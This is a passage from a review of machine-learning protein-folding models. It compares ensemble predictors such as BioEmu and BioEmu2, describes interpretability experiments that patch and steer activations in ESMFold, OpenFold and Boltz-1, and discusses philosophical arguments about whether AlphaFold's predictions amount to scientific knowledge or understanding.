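- *Static Recovery Is Not Dynamic Stability* (2026) compared BioEmu with direct simulation on ten designed proteins. The overlap with contacts in reference simulations was 0.49 for BioEmu and 0.64 for direct simulation. The reference was itself a simulation, which may have favoured the direct method.
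- *Folding without glutamine* used BioEmu on 600 proteins and obtained no usable ensemble for 103 of them.
- *Seek and You Shall Fold* (2025) describes five proteins whose experimental folds BioEmu got wrong or struggled to reproduce. The researchers were looking for difficult cases, so this doesn't indicate how often BioEmu fails.
- *Expanding Protein Structure Prediction into Conformational State Space* (2026) warns that an incorrect starting structure can lead to an incorrect ensemble, as with pro-interleukin-18.

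Comparisons between ensemble predictors are harder to interpret. AlphaFlow is an earlier model, made by retraining AlphaFold to generate varied structures. For two of the three proteins that *DyProL* examined, AlphaFlow produced mostly bound shapes, while BioEmu produced both bound and unbound ones. But *Aligning Protein Conformation Ensemble Generation with Physical Feedback* (2025) found that BioEmu predicted flexibility less accurately than ConfDiff, with a correlation of 0.71 compared with ConfDiff's 0.85. ConfDiff, unlike BioEmu, had been fine-tuned on ATLAS, the database from which the test simulations came.

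Zha and colleagues also used the ATLAS simulations, which last only 100 nanoseconds each. Olsson and colleagues point out that a correctly predicted rare state will look like an error if the reference simulation was too short to reach it. They also show that standard flexibility scores can be nearly identical for ensembles with very different proportions of each state.

### Rates and pathways

An equilibrium ensemble does not determine how fast a protein folds. If HP35 folded and unfolded a thousand times more slowly, its ratio of folded to unfolded molecules, and hence its stability, would be the same. So a model could predict every proportion correctly and still get every rate wrong, as Olsson and colleagues note. BioEmu does not predict rates. Its samples have no order in time, so the partly folded shapes among them are possible intermediates but do not form a pathway.

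Its successor, *BioEmu2* (Gastegger, Foster and colleagues, 2026), is designed to predict changes over time. The network was trained on pairs of snapshots from the same simulation. Given a starting structure and a time gap, it generates a possible later structure without calculating the motion in between. Repeating this step produces a trajectory.

One test began with two ligands beside the open form of the enzyme adenylate kinase. The enzyme closed within 50 microseconds in about 40% of 50 trajectories, and in none without the ligands. In another test, part of the protein PUMA, which is disordered on its own, folded as it bound to a partner. It bound in 78% of 500 trajectories, and in about three-quarters of these it first passed through a helical shape that differs from the final one. Experimenters could test this specific prediction about the mechanism.

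However, nearly all the simulations used to train BioEmu2 on motion lasted a microsecond or less, while each PUMA trajectory covered 6.5 milliseconds. Gastegger and colleagues say users should treat predicted rates and pathways for slow processes as "qualitative hypotheses". The evidence is better for fast motions. Over 100 nanoseconds, most of the 78 systems they tested moved away from their earlier shapes at about the same rate as in simulations, and most of the exceptions changed too quickly.

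BioEmu2 can also model several molecules together, but the original BioEmu is still better at predicting the ensembles of single proteins. Gastegger and colleagues think this is because they have not yet trained BioEmu2 on measured stabilities.

### What comes from physical theory

BioEmu's success depended on physical theory. All of its simulation data came from force fields, and its developers used statistical mechanics to correct the proportions of different conformations. In Gastegger and colleagues' tests, networks that had not been trained on simulations did much worse than BioEmu2, but the tests treated simulations as the correct answers and so favoured networks trained on them.

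The theory describes the forces between atoms but doesn't include a compact account of folding. It was also not accurate enough by itself. Lewis and colleagues chose one force field because others produced false misfolded shapes, and they trusted measured stabilities more than simulated ones.

A network trained on a theory's results is also less flexible than the theory. A chemist can run a force field at a different temperature, or add a membrane or a drug. BioEmu covers single chains in water at 300 K and has no explicit energy function that a user could apply to new conditions. Lewis and colleagues expect that simulations will still be needed to produce training data and check predictions.

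BioEmu can still help to explain a change in stability. In one small designed protein, replacing an isoleucine with proline reduced the measured stability by 2.1 kcal/mol. BioEmu predicted a loss of 1.8 kcal/mol, and its structures showed that the helix containing the mutation had become less stable. A program that predicts only the change in stability could not show which part of the protein was affected. But a chemist still has to explain why proline disrupts the helix: its ring restricts the backbone, and its nitrogen has no hydrogen to form the usual hydrogen bond. BioEmu estimates the total change in stability without dividing it among the forces that cause it.

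## What experiments inside folding networks have found

Most of the tests described so far change a network's input and examine its output. Researchers can also read or change any of the many intermediate values, called activations, that a network computes for each protein. Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) did this in *Two Stages of Folding* with ESMFold, Boltz-1 and OpenFold (a reimplementation of AlphaFold 2). Each network has a trunk of about 48 blocks that, like AlphaFold 2's Evoformer, updates one table for residues and another for pairs of residues.

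### Turning a helix into a hairpin

Lu and colleagues mainly used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. They wanted to find out where in the trunk a network settles on a hairpin of two strands or on a pair of helices. One patch works like this:

1. Run the network on a "donor" protein that contains a hairpin, and save the activations for the residues in it.
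2. Run the network on a "target" protein that has helices, and overwrite the activations for a stretch of 15–20 residues with the donor's.
3. Let the run finish, and use a standard program to check whether the predicted structure now has a hairpin in that stretch.

The target's sequence is unchanged, so if a hairpin appears, the copied activations were enough to change the prediction. Lu and colleagues also did the reverse, copying activations from helices into hairpins. They used 200 target proteins, half helical and half with hairpins, and ran about 10,000 patches.

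Overwriting both tables in every block produced the donor's shape about 40% of the time. Patches before or after ESMFold's trunk worked much less often. Pasting the donor's amino acids into the target's sequence also produced fewer hairpins than patching the trunk did. This suggests that the donor's activations carry information about the rest of the donor protein as well as the chemistry of the short stretch being patched.

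The team then patched one table in one block at a time. These are the highest success rates for any single block among the first 12 and the last 12:

| Network | Residue table, early | Residue table, late | Pair table, early | Pair table, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESMFold | 36.8% | 0% | 0.1% | 15.1% |
| OpenFold | 33.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 29.6% |
| Boltz-1 | 5.7% | 0% | 25.6% | 27.5% |

In ESMFold and OpenFold, the residue table matters early and the pair table matters late. Lu and colleagues describe the same two stages in Boltz-1, but its pair table matters almost throughout. This may be because Boltz-1 copies information from the residue table to the pair table only in its first four blocks, so nothing overwrites a patched pair table afterwards.

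### From chemistry to distances

To see what happens in the early blocks, Lu and colleagues measured how far a patch moves the pair table from the target's values toward the donor's:

α = (patched − target) · (donor − target) / |donor − target|²

Each word stands for a list of numbers from the pair table, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose each list has only two numbers, with the target at (0, 0), the donor at (4, 2) and the patched run at (3, 1). Then α = (3 × 4 + 1 × 2) / (16 + 4) = 0.7, so the patch has moved the table 70% of the way from the target to the donor.

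Patching ESMFold's residue table at the first block made the pair table donor-like within about ten blocks. Blocking the route from the residue table to the pair table during those blocks prevented this change. Patching the pair table directly at the first block had no lasting effect. The early blocks therefore write information about the residues into the pair table, and after that, changing the residue table no longer changes the prediction.

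Electric charge is part of this information. Lu and colleagues calculated a "charge direction", the difference between the average activations of positively charged residues and those of negatively charged ones. Adding a multiple of such a direction to a network's activations is called steering. In natural hairpins, opposite charges facing each other across the two strands can help hold them together, so the team steered one of two neighbouring helices toward positive charge and the other toward negative, without changing the sequence.

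They made a second direction for hydrophobicity, using only uncharged residues. Many helices have an oily side that faces the protein's core and a water-loving side that faces out. They steered the oily side toward water-loving and the water-loving side toward oily, then measured how much of the oily side ended up exposed to water.

| Network | Hairpins formed by charge steering | Exposure of the oily side, before and after |
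|---|---|---|
| ESMFold | 20% | 23% → 66% |
| OpenFold | 20% | 23% → 62% |
| Boltz-1 | 8% | 23% → 47% |

In a control for the charge result, half of the random directions of the same size produced hairpins in 0.2% of cases or fewer, and 95% did so in less than 1%. The sign of the charge also mattered. Steering both strands of an existing hairpin in ESMFold toward the same charge moved them about 10 ångströms apart. Steering for hydrophobicity also worked only in the early blocks.

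These results show that the networks use something closely related to charge and oiliness, but not that they calculate electrical forces. A network would respond the same way if it had learned that opposite charges often face each other in solved hairpins. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their charge direction could include other properties that charged residues share.

In the late blocks, the pair table holds distances in a form that a very simple formula can read:

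predicted distance(i, j) = w · z(i, j) + b

Here z(i, j) is the list of numbers for residues i and j, and w and b are fitted to known examples. By the late blocks, this formula accounted for about 90% of the variation in distance. Changing z along w to bring two helices together produced hairpins in 16–18% of cases. Changing z in the opposite direction moved the chosen residues apart by 10.9 ångströms on average, compared with 0.2 ångströms for changes in a random direction.

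### Larger structures and transfers between networks

A hairpin is a small, local structure, so Lu and colleagues also tried to create contacts between segments that were typically 132 residues apart in the sequence. Patching the pair table produced the intended contact in 46–73% of cases, depending on the network, while random changes of the same size did so in 6–9%. At least about 80% of the new contacts between the segments were also present in the donor, so the patches did more than compact the protein. Copying a four-stranded sheet was harder, and pair-table patches gave the correct arrangement of strands in only 21–28% of cases.

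The three networks also store pair information in similar ways. Lu and colleagues found a fixed conversion, essentially a rotation, that turns one network's pair table into an approximation of another's. In single-block patches into ESMFold, its own activations produced hairpins at most 22% of the time, compared with 15% for converted activations from OpenFold and 10% for those from Boltz-1. Transfers into the other two networks worked less well, succeeding only 20–37% as often as each network's own activations.

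Swaps at the end of the trunk were more successful. When the team gave one network's finished pair table to another network's coordinate-building part, 65–78% of hairpins were preserved. For one protein, ESMFold predicted the experimental fold while OpenFold and Boltz-1 predicted the same wrong one. Copying ESMFold's pair table into OpenFold corrected OpenFold's prediction, but only at block 28 or later, because the remaining blocks overwrote anything copied in earlier.

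Lu and colleagues interpret the similarities as different designs converging on a shared way of organising the problem. The convergence is real, but it is less surprising because the trunks of ESMFold and OpenFold both derive from AlphaFold 2, and all three networks learned from largely the same databank.

### Limits of the patching experiments

The main single-block analysis included only the roughly 4,000 pairs of proteins for which the full patch had worked. This selection raised the success rates. For example, ESMFold's late pair-table patches succeeded in 25% of the selected cases but only 15% of all cases. The pattern across early and late blocks was the same in both sets, so the selection affects the size of the effect more than the conclusion. Patches also worked less often in long proteins. The full patch succeeded in 38–43% of cases for the shortest group and 25–28% for proteins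 of more than 800 residues.

Many of the altered structures have physical flaws. After charge steering, about a third of the structures from ESMFold and OpenFold had clashing atoms, compared with 7% and 20% of their ordinary predictions. Even a structure without clashes is not evidence of how the target protein would behave in a laboratory. The protein's sequence has not changed, so it would presumably keep its helices. Lu and colleagues say that they have not fully documented some of their later controls, and that their released code covers only the main experiments on ESMFold.

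The two stages describe the order in which a network computes, which need not be the order in which a real protein folds. The same caveat applies to the intermediate shapes that Outeiral and colleagues examined. In a real chain, charges act on the atoms throughout folding, so they are not settled before the distances. The order of the stages is also partly expected, because the network starts with amino acids and ends with coordinates. The steering results are more informative, because the networks could have relied on memorised sequence patterns without using charge.

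### Stored pairs of sequence motifs

ESMFold gets its evolutionary information from ESM-2, the protein language model that provides the input to its trunk. *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* (Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues, 2024) considers three explanations of how ESM-2 stores this information: it has learned the physics of folding, it looks up whole folds, or it looks up pairs of short segments that usually touch.

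Two observations are evidence against the idea that folding networks have learned physics. First, ESM-2 does better on proteins with many similar sequences in its training data, which should not matter to a program that calculates forces. Second, folding networks predict implausible structures for shortened versions of proteins, which cells sometimes make by cutting a piece out of a gene's message. One such version of human myoglobin lacks two of the usual helices. AlphaFold 2, ESMFold and a third program all predicted that the rest of the protein keeps its normal shape, to within about 1 ångström. This is implausible because it would leave a large oily patch exposed to water where the missing helices used to be. Zhang and colleagues found the same problem in most of 18 such proteins, often in predictions made with high confidence, though nobody has measured these proteins' real structures.

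To extract what ESM-2 had stored, the team invented a calculation called the categorical Jacobian. ESM-2 gives a score to each amino acid at each position of a sequence. The calculation changes one residue at a time and records how all the scores respond:

J(i, A; j, B) = score of B at position j after changing position i to A − the same score before the change

For HP35, this takes 35 × 20 = 700 altered sequences. The result has the same form as the couplings e_ij(A, B) in a Potts model, and applying the calculation to a Potts model gives back exactly those couplings, so the two methods can be compared directly. On average across 1,431 proteins, 80% of the top-ranked long-range contacts from ESM-2 were correct, compared with 67% for a simple coupling model fitted to each protein's alignment. *Protein contacts are already in the attention* (2026) extends the comparison to nine versions of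 protein language models and proposes a method that needs only one run of the network.

Zhang and colleagues then hid a whole sequence except for two 11-residue segments that touch in the folded protein. They gradually revealed more residues and checked when ESM-2 predicted the contact again. For segments close together in the sequence, revealing about 16 residues on the outer side of each segment recovered half of the contacts. Revealing neighbouring residues was about three times as effective as revealing random ones. Contacts often returned abruptly. In the bacterial protein SusD, a contact between two helices was absent from the predictions with 13 neighbouring residues revealed on each side and fully present with 14. This looks like recognition of a stored motif, which favours the third possibility.

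Storing pairs of segments would also save space. A complete set of couplings for about 20,000 protein families of 256 residues each would need

20,000 × (256 × 255 / 2) × 20² ≈ 261 billion numbers

If each residue has only four contacts worth storing, and each pair is counted once, the total falls to about 4 billion. ESM-2 stops improving much at a similar number of parameters, around 3 billion. The match is suggestive but depends on rough assumptions about how many contacts matter.

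Zhang and colleagues point out that the experiment does not rule out some recognition of whole folds. In *Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction*, Nainani, Reimer and colleagues (2025) used the abrupt changes to look for the parts of ESM-2 responsible. For two enzymes, they compared runs just below and just above the jump. In both, early layers contained units that respond to very short patterns, such as an isoleucine two positions further along. Later layers contained units that respond to particular families of protein domains, and these depended on the early ones. ESM-2 therefore seems to use both motifs and families, at least for these two proteins. In one enzyme, some of the units that mattered most normally respond to unrelated families, which is harder to explain as simple lookup.

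### Sparse autoencoders in ESMFold's trunk

The units that Nainani and colleagues studied came from a sparse autoencoder. Single activations are usually hard to interpret because each one takes part in representing many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that rewrites a list of activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary:

features = the k largest values of (activations × W₁ + b₁), with all others set to zero

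reconstruction = features × W₂ + b₂

Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to make the reconstruction match the original activations as closely as possible. Because only k features can be active at once, each one tends to specialise. Researchers then look at the residues that activate a feature most strongly and try to give it a name, such as "buried leucine".

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, Not Sequence*, trained these dictionaries on five blocks of ESMFold's trunk. They replaced each residue's 1,024 activations with 16 active features out of 8,192, which accounted for 86–90% of the variation. A language model then named 8,567 features. Of those in the pair table, 91% described geometry, such as contacts between strands. Those in the residue table described a mixture of geometry and sequence information. This agrees with the division between the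 tables that Lu and colleagues found by patching.

Liu and colleagues also tested what the trunk adds to ESM-2. They trained a simple classifier to identify pairs of touching residues, first from ESM-2's final activations alone and then with the trunk's features added. Its AUROC, the chance of scoring a touching pair above a non-touching one, rose from 0.64 to 0.95. Adding the trunk's features did not improve predictions of whether a residue is buried, and barely improved predictions of whether it belongs to an enzyme's active site. The team concludes that the trunk computes geometry that ESM-2 lacks. This is probably too strong, because Zhang and colleagues extracted accurate contacts from ESM-2 by other means. The trunk may partly be converting contacts that ESM-2 already encodes implicitly into a form that a simple classifier can use.

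In the final step, the team traced which features influence which others from block to block. Known biochemistry supported about 73% of these links. One supported link runs from a feature for leucine to one for long-range contacts, which makes sense because leucines tend to be buried and buried residues touch. One rejected link runs from glycine and histidine to disulfide bonds, which only cysteines can form. Some of the accepted explanations are loose enough to justify almost any link, such as that acidic residues tend to be exposed "and exposed residues tend to pair". When the team switched features off, the linked features changed 1.42 times as much as in a matched control, so the links are real on average but not especially strong.

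### Weakening AlphaFold 2's weights

Mehta changed AlphaFold 2's weights instead of its activations. In the first d blocks, every weight was replaced as follows:

new weight = λ × local average of the old weights

At the main setting, where λ was 0.75, the averaging accounted for less than 1% of the change, so the procedure mostly scaled those blocks down by a quarter. Mehta increased d from 1 to 48 and recorded how the predicted structure deteriorated.

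For ubiquitin, Mehta divided the native contacts into three groups based on earlier folding experiments. Of 192 combinations of settings, 84 broke more than half of the contacts in every group at some value of d. In all 84, the contacts around a short helix and a nearby loop broke first. The folding nucleus, in which the first hairpin packs against the main helix, outlasted both other groups in 67 cases and tied with one of them in 17. Experiments had established the same order of stability, which is not necessarily the order in which the protein folds.

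Random changes of the same size broke the chain itself in 80% of runs, often in dozens of places, whereas Mehta's changes did so in 18%, usually by stretching a single bond. The ordered response is therefore not simply what happens after any damage. All five of AlphaFold 2's separately trained versions also began to lose the structure at nearly the same depth.

The result has simpler explanations than a learned theory of stability. The nucleus consists mostly of residues near one another in the sequence, and a weakened network may keep local structure longest, much as such structure appeared first in Chang and Perez's runs without an alignment. Ubiquitin and its relatives are also very common in the Protein Data Bank. Mehta used much smaller alignments than usual so that the weights would have more influence, and did not test the default size. Some of the response clearly reflects the network's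 design. For instance, weakening exactly three blocks destroyed the structure, but weakening four barely changed it.

The same method failed to find the ground-state fold of the clock protein KaiB. Mehta produced 71,775 structures, starting from AlphaFold 2's usual prediction, the fold-switched state. As the weights weakened, the structures grew less similar to both folds. Only 31 passed the usual threshold for similarity to the ground state, and none of those had its characteristic sheet. Mehta suggests that the network cannot reach this fold from the protein's sequence and alignment. But AlphaFold 2 did predict the ground state when Wayment-Steele and colleagues gave it an alignment of only a KaiB's closest relatives. The weights can evidently produce the fold from a suitable alignment, so weakening them seems a poor way to find it.

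### New biology or known chemistry

So far, these experiments have taught researchers much more about the networks than about protein folding. Biochemists already knew that opposite charges attract, that oily side chains avoid water and that ubiquitin's nucleus is its most stable part. In most of the studies, researchers also judged whether an experiment had worked by checking its results against existing knowledge. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, describes the motifs it identified as "well characterised". This is a sensible way to test a new method, but it cannot reveal new facts about proteins.

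Any discovery in Liu and colleagues' results would have to be among the 27% of links that known biochemistry does not support. Those links could also come from badly named features or ESMFold's mistakes, and the published examples look more like mistakes than discoveries. Telling them apart would require laboratory experiments.

Mehta makes one prediction that goes beyond known results, about alpha-synuclein, a disordered protein involved in Parkinson's disease. AlphaFold 2's five versions gave five different ranges of shapes for it, and Mehta predicts that the shapes found in future measurements will fall where all five ranges overlap. The prediction covers only the protein's overall size and the distance between its ends, so it would be weak evidence even if it came true.

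These experiments have given biologists a specific reason to distrust confident predictions for shortened proteins. In *FoldSAE*, Szymczak, Zarzecki and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to control RFdiffusion, a network that designs new protein backbones. Strengthening the features associated with helices produced designs with more helices, but strengthening them too much made the structures collapse.

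Lu and colleagues leave biological discovery to future work and suggest starting with haemagglutinin, a protein on the surface of the influenza virus that changes shape in acid. Certain histidines affect how acidic the surroundings must be for this change to happen. Histidine tends to gain a positive charge in acid, so researchers could steer the charge of individual histidines inside a network, see which ones alter the predicted structure, and compare the results with measured structures and mutants. If this identified a histidine that nobody had tested, and mutating it changed the protein's response to acid, biologists would have learned something new by studying the inside of a folding network.

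## Whether accurate prediction amounts to scientific understanding

AlphaFold gives biologists accurate structures but no account of why proteins take them. Philosophers of science disagree about whether a biologist who takes a structure from AlphaFold's database, and never tests it, knows the structure. They also disagree about whether that biologist is any closer to explaining why the chain takes that shape. These are separate questions because someone can know a protein's structure without understanding why it has that structure. For example, anyone can learn from a crystallographer that HP35 has three helices without learning why.

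### Zakharova's trilemma

Zakharova (2025), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, sets out three claims that are plausible one at a time but can't all be true:

1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. An untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows from theories, laws or mechanisms that are themselves scientific knowledge.
3. Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque, meaning that no human knows it or has any way of getting at it.

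Most of AlphaFold's predicted structures are untested. If they count as knowledge anyway, then by the second claim they must rest on a known principle. No human knows such a principle, so it would have to be in the network's weights, where nobody can read it, and the third claim rules that out.

An example supports each claim. Biologists rely on AlphaFold's structures every day. Astronomers know that Halley's comet will return in 2061, but only because they know the laws that govern its orbit. A "science guru" who kept correctly guessing future Nobel discoveries would not be producing scientific knowledge by guessing. If a black box full of information fell from the sky, it would be odd to call its contents scientific knowledge before anyone could open it.

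Someone who rejects the first claim has to treat AlphaFold's structures as hypotheses until an experimenter tests them. Zakharova thinks this only changes the label, because scientists use predicted and measured structures in the same way. But scientists sometimes use them differently. Lupas's laboratory, for example, started with AlphaFold's model of a microbial receptor and then used its own X-ray data to determine whether the model was right. "Hypothesis" was also the better word for AlphaFold's structure of pro-interleukin-18, which is wrong. Still, if a protein has many known relatives and a high confidence score, it seems too strict to say that nobody knows its structure, especially as measured structures can be wrong too.

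Anyone who rejects the second claim accepts that a good track record is enough. Zakharova compares this to a lottery, where a person who knows that one ticket in a million wins still doesn't know that their own ticket will lose. But every ticket has the same odds, whereas AlphaFold's confidence scores help separate good predictions from bad ones. The scores are imperfect, so the comparison still partly applies to any single structure.

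Zakharova also considers a weaker second claim, which would admit predictions that researchers derive from enough data by methods that filter out errors. This would admit AlphaFold but not the guru. Zakharova rejects the claim because it shows only that the predictions are reliable, and the principle behind them still isn't knowledge. But biologists know part of that principle, because EVfold predicted structures from coevolution by steps a person can follow. AlphaFold extracts more information from the same kind of alignment by steps nobody can fully state, so the difference seems to be one of degree.

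Zakharova instead rejects the third claim, drawing on the philosopher Alexander Bird's view that science as an institution can know things that no individual knows. For Bird, scientific knowledge must take the form of a claim, come from a process that tends to weed out falsehoods, and inform further research or decisions. A textbook in a library can meet these conditions even if nobody remembers what it says. Zakharova argues that AlphaFold's hidden principle also meets them, because it influences research through the structures AlphaFold predicts.

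This option seems the hardest of the three to defend. It assumes that AlphaFold contains a principle of folding, which Zakharova grants for the sake of argument, leaving open whether the network relies on shortcuts instead. The evidence that AlphaFold learned an energy function supports only a loose version of such a principle, and the evidence that it learned a folding pathway is weaker. Even if there is a principle, nobody has checked whether it is true. CASP's assessors check structures, and a wrong account can give right answers, as when a simulation of HP35 produced nearly the correct folding time by a mechanism that later failed its test. Replacing the second claim with its weaker version is much easier to defend.

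### Guiding a discovery or justifying a claim

The network's opacity may matter for only some uses of its predictions. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) distinguishes between using a network to find a promising idea and using its output as the finding. Opacity is a problem only in the second case, because the claim then depends on the network for support.

One of Duede's examples comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected a connection between a knot's geometry and an algebraic quantity called its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance. They then worked out which measurements the predictions depended on most, narrowed these to three, guessed a formula, and revised it after constructing counterexamples. Finally, they proved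 the revised version, and readers can check the proof without trusting the network.

The other example is about earthquake aftershocks. The best theory of where they occur had an AUROC of 0.583, barely better than guessing, while a neural network reached 0.85. Researchers compared the network's maps with known physical quantities and found that three measures of stress, none of them an input or output of the network, accounted for nearly all the variation in its predictions. This finding gave them a reason to revise the theory, and the revised theory then had to pass its own tests.

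Duede cites the first AlphaFold as a case where the output is the finding, but that depends on how researchers use the network. It is true for a chemist who designs a drug around an untested structure, but not for Lupas's laboratory, where the X-ray data provided the justification, or for Chang and Perez, who suggested treating AlphaFold's apparent folding pathways as hypotheses for experimenters.

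Duede adds that past accuracy usually doesn't meet a discipline's standards for justification. Structural biology may be an exception, because few fields have anything like CASP's blind tests. But CASP results support only the kinds of predictions that CASP tests, which are mostly of single native structures.

### Sullivan on opacity and evidence

A structure can count as knowledge without explaining anything. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, asks when a network can help people understand the thing it models, and argues that opacity is not the main obstacle. Her argument has four steps:

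1. People can learn about the world from a model without knowing how every part of it runs.
2. Neural networks are not completely closed. Their designers know how they trained and tested them, and can check roughly which features of the input matter.
3. Some networks that are equally opaque nevertheless provide different amounts of understanding.
4. What differs is the evidence connecting each model to the world. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty".

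She uses Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods for the first step. Two kinds of coin sit on a checkerboard, and a coin moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. The board ends up segregated whether a computer or a person moves the coins. The model shows how mild preferences could divide a city. Establishing that they do requires evidence about real people, which researchers did not begin to collect until many years later.

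The third step rests on three networks. One, trained on the medical records of more than 700,000 patients, predicted illnesses. It did surprisingly badly on uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because it partly tracked doctors' decisions to order tests, and diabetes tests are routine. A second network recognised skin cancer from photographs. Sullivan says it provides more understanding because dermatologists already have good evidence linking a mole's appearance to cancer. The third predicted which of two men was gay from dating-site photographs, and was right 91% of the time when given five pictures of each. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth. But the network relied partly on grooming and on conventions for profile pictures, which have nothing to do with those hormones.

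Sullivan's test gives different results for AlphaFold depending on the question. The evidence linking its output to native structures is excellent, but the evidence linking its intermediate shapes to real folding is poor. Both results seem right, and a general objection to black boxes would not distinguish between the two questions.

Sullivan's first step is harder to apply to AlphaFold. She points out that a climate scientist can use a program that computes factorials without knowing which of two methods it uses. But the scientist knows what a factorial is, whereas nobody can state the function that AlphaFold computes from alignments to coordinates except by pointing to the network, even with strong evidence that the coordinates are right.

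Sullivan has since developed the view in two papers. *Do ML models represent their targets?* treats scientific networks as highly idealised toy models, like Schelling's board. This fits AlphaFold badly, because AlphaFold is complicated and gets right most of the detail that a simple toy model would leave out. The subtitle of Jensen's (2025) reply, *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty: ML Models as Phenomenological Models*, suggests a closer match. A phenomenological model describes a regularity without deriving it from underlying causes. Sullivan's other paper, *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, accepts that people need more transparency when a mistake would do more harm.

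### What an explanation would require

Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), objects that good evidence for a network's predictions need not explain them. People may know that a network tracks correlations in the world very accurately without knowing whether it uses laws or causes. In earlier joint work, Beisbart argued that Sullivan's examples do not explain how things actually happen.

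Beisbart draws five conditions for explanatory understanding from existing philosophical accounts. They concern a scientist who trains a network, reads off a prediction and is then asked why it is true. Beisbart leaves out networks that someone has designed around one specific problem, which would exclude AlphaFold, but the conditions are general enough to try on its prediction for HP35:

| Condition | AlphaFold's prediction for HP35 |
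|---|---|
| There is an explanation: an argument that cites a law, cause or mechanism, or fits a pattern covering many cases, without irrelevant detail | Unclear, because nobody has restated the weights as claims about proteins |
| The explanation is at least largely correct | Nobody can check until someone states it |
| The scientist accepts it | Only indirectly, by believing that the network contains some explanation |
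| The scientist can use it to answer new questions | Only by running the network again |
| The scientist has good reason to accept it | The track record supports the structure, not a particular reason for it |

On the third condition, Beisbart compares the scientist to someone who doesn't know the address of a party but trusts that a friend does. On the fourth, one could reply that a scientist with a computer can answer any "what if" question by changing the input. Beisbart answers that the understanding would then belong to the scientist and computer together, when the question was about the human. A more practical problem for proteins is that the computer's answers are sometimes poor, especially for mutations that should severely disrupt the protein.

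Success across a very wide range of cases might suggest that a network had found the relevant laws. Beisbart does not object to this inference in principle but thinks that present networks cover too narrow a range and could succeed through correlations alone. AlphaFold covers a wider range than most, but it usually missed one of the structures of proteins with two folds, and AlphaFold 3 often placed molecules in binding sites that could no longer hold them. Such networks may contain parts of an explanation, since changing a representation of electric charge inside one can turn predicted helices into a hairpin, but a few physically meaningful quantities fall far short of explaining one protein's fold.

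### Orbits, where the law is known

Nobody can compare AlphaFold's weights with the true law of folding, because nobody has that law. Planetary motion makes a better test. Newton's law gives the force between two bodies as

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the paths of planets in many simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the planets' next positions accurately. They then trained it a little further to calculate the force on a planet. This should have been easy if the network had organised its predictions around Newton's law of gravitation, because the masses and distances that determine a planet's orbit also determine the force on it.

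The network did badly. The team also searched for the formula that best described the forces it predicted, and found a nonsensical law of gravity that changed with the sample of solar systems. The network seems to have predicted orbits using rules of thumb that worked for little else. This is possible because a planet's path is a smooth, repeating curve that one can extend without thinking about forces. Kepler, for example, described the planets' ellipses decades before Newton explained them.

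The experiment is a clear counterexample to the idea that a network must have found the underlying law if its predictions are accurate enough. It measures whether what the network learned carries over to a new problem, which is much of what people want from a law. It doesn't show that such networks never find a law. This network may even have contained some trace of Newton's law, because a short period of extra training might fail to bring it out.

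In another experiment on orbits, described by Beisbart, a network did recover Newton's law of gravitation. Lemos and colleagues trained the network in 2023 on observations of the real solar system, then used a formula search to identify the law it had learned. But they had designed the network so that its connections represented forces between pairs of bodies, and they had assumed Newton's second and third laws. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". The result was still an achievement, because the network had to learn many interactions at once.

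The closest equivalent for proteins is Masters and colleagues' test of altered binding sites. As in the orbit test, the researchers took networks that did well on their usual task and changed the problem in a way that is easy to account for with physics.

### How much theory AlphaFold contains

Lemos and colleagues succeeded partly because of the assumptions they built into their model, and AlphaFold's designers built in many too. Andrews (2025) argues in *The Immortal Science of ML* that machine learning without theory is impossible. Machine learning generalizes from known examples to new cases, which requires assumptions that the examples can't supply, a point that goes back to the philosopher David Hume. The "no free lunch" theorems, a related mathematical result, show that, averaged over every possible pattern in the data, no learning method does better than any other. A method therefore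 succeeds only when its assumptions suit the patterns in its data.

Andrews finds theory in the choice and preparation of AlphaFold's data, the design of its network, the measure of error used to train it, and the way biologists judge its results. Andrews contrasts this with a popular method for studying gene activity in single cells, which reduces hundreds of thousands of measurements per data set to a two-dimensional plot with coloured clusters. Its users often praise it for imposing no assumptions on the data. Two critics, Tara Chari and Lior Pachter, tried part of the procedure on a known shape, and the resulting plot hid the shape and showed groups that did not exist.

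Kieval and Westerblad, in *Deep Learning as Method-Learning*, argue that AlphaFold's designers have a kind of understanding that doesn't depend on explanation. They call it pragmatic understanding, or knowing how to do something reliably. For example, the designers knew that residues far apart along a chain can touch, so they chose attention, which doesn't favour neighbouring positions over distant ones. The triangle updates are another example. Kieval and Westerblad overstate their effect by saying that the updates force the distances to obey the triangle inequality, but choosing them clearly took skill and knowledge of proteins.

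Andrews counts any prior knowledge or conception of a subject as theory, and is right that AlphaFold is not free of theory in that sense. But the designers could have had such knowledge without having a theory of folding, and Kieval and Westerblad don't claim that they had one. The skill Kieval and Westerblad describe would help someone build a better predictor, but it would not help a biochemist work out why replacing an alanine with a valine makes HP35 less stable.

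### Whether a theory has to be simple

Another defence of AlphaFold, from a 2024 preprint, is that it gives a "better-reduced" description of folding than physics does. If understanding means reducing many facts to a smaller description, AlphaFold might provide it even though nobody can interpret its weights.

A rough count shows how much depends on what one measures. Suppose that the average chain in AlphaFold's database has 300 residues and that three coordinates locate each one. With 200 million structures, the full list has

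200 million × 300 × 3 = 180 billion numbers

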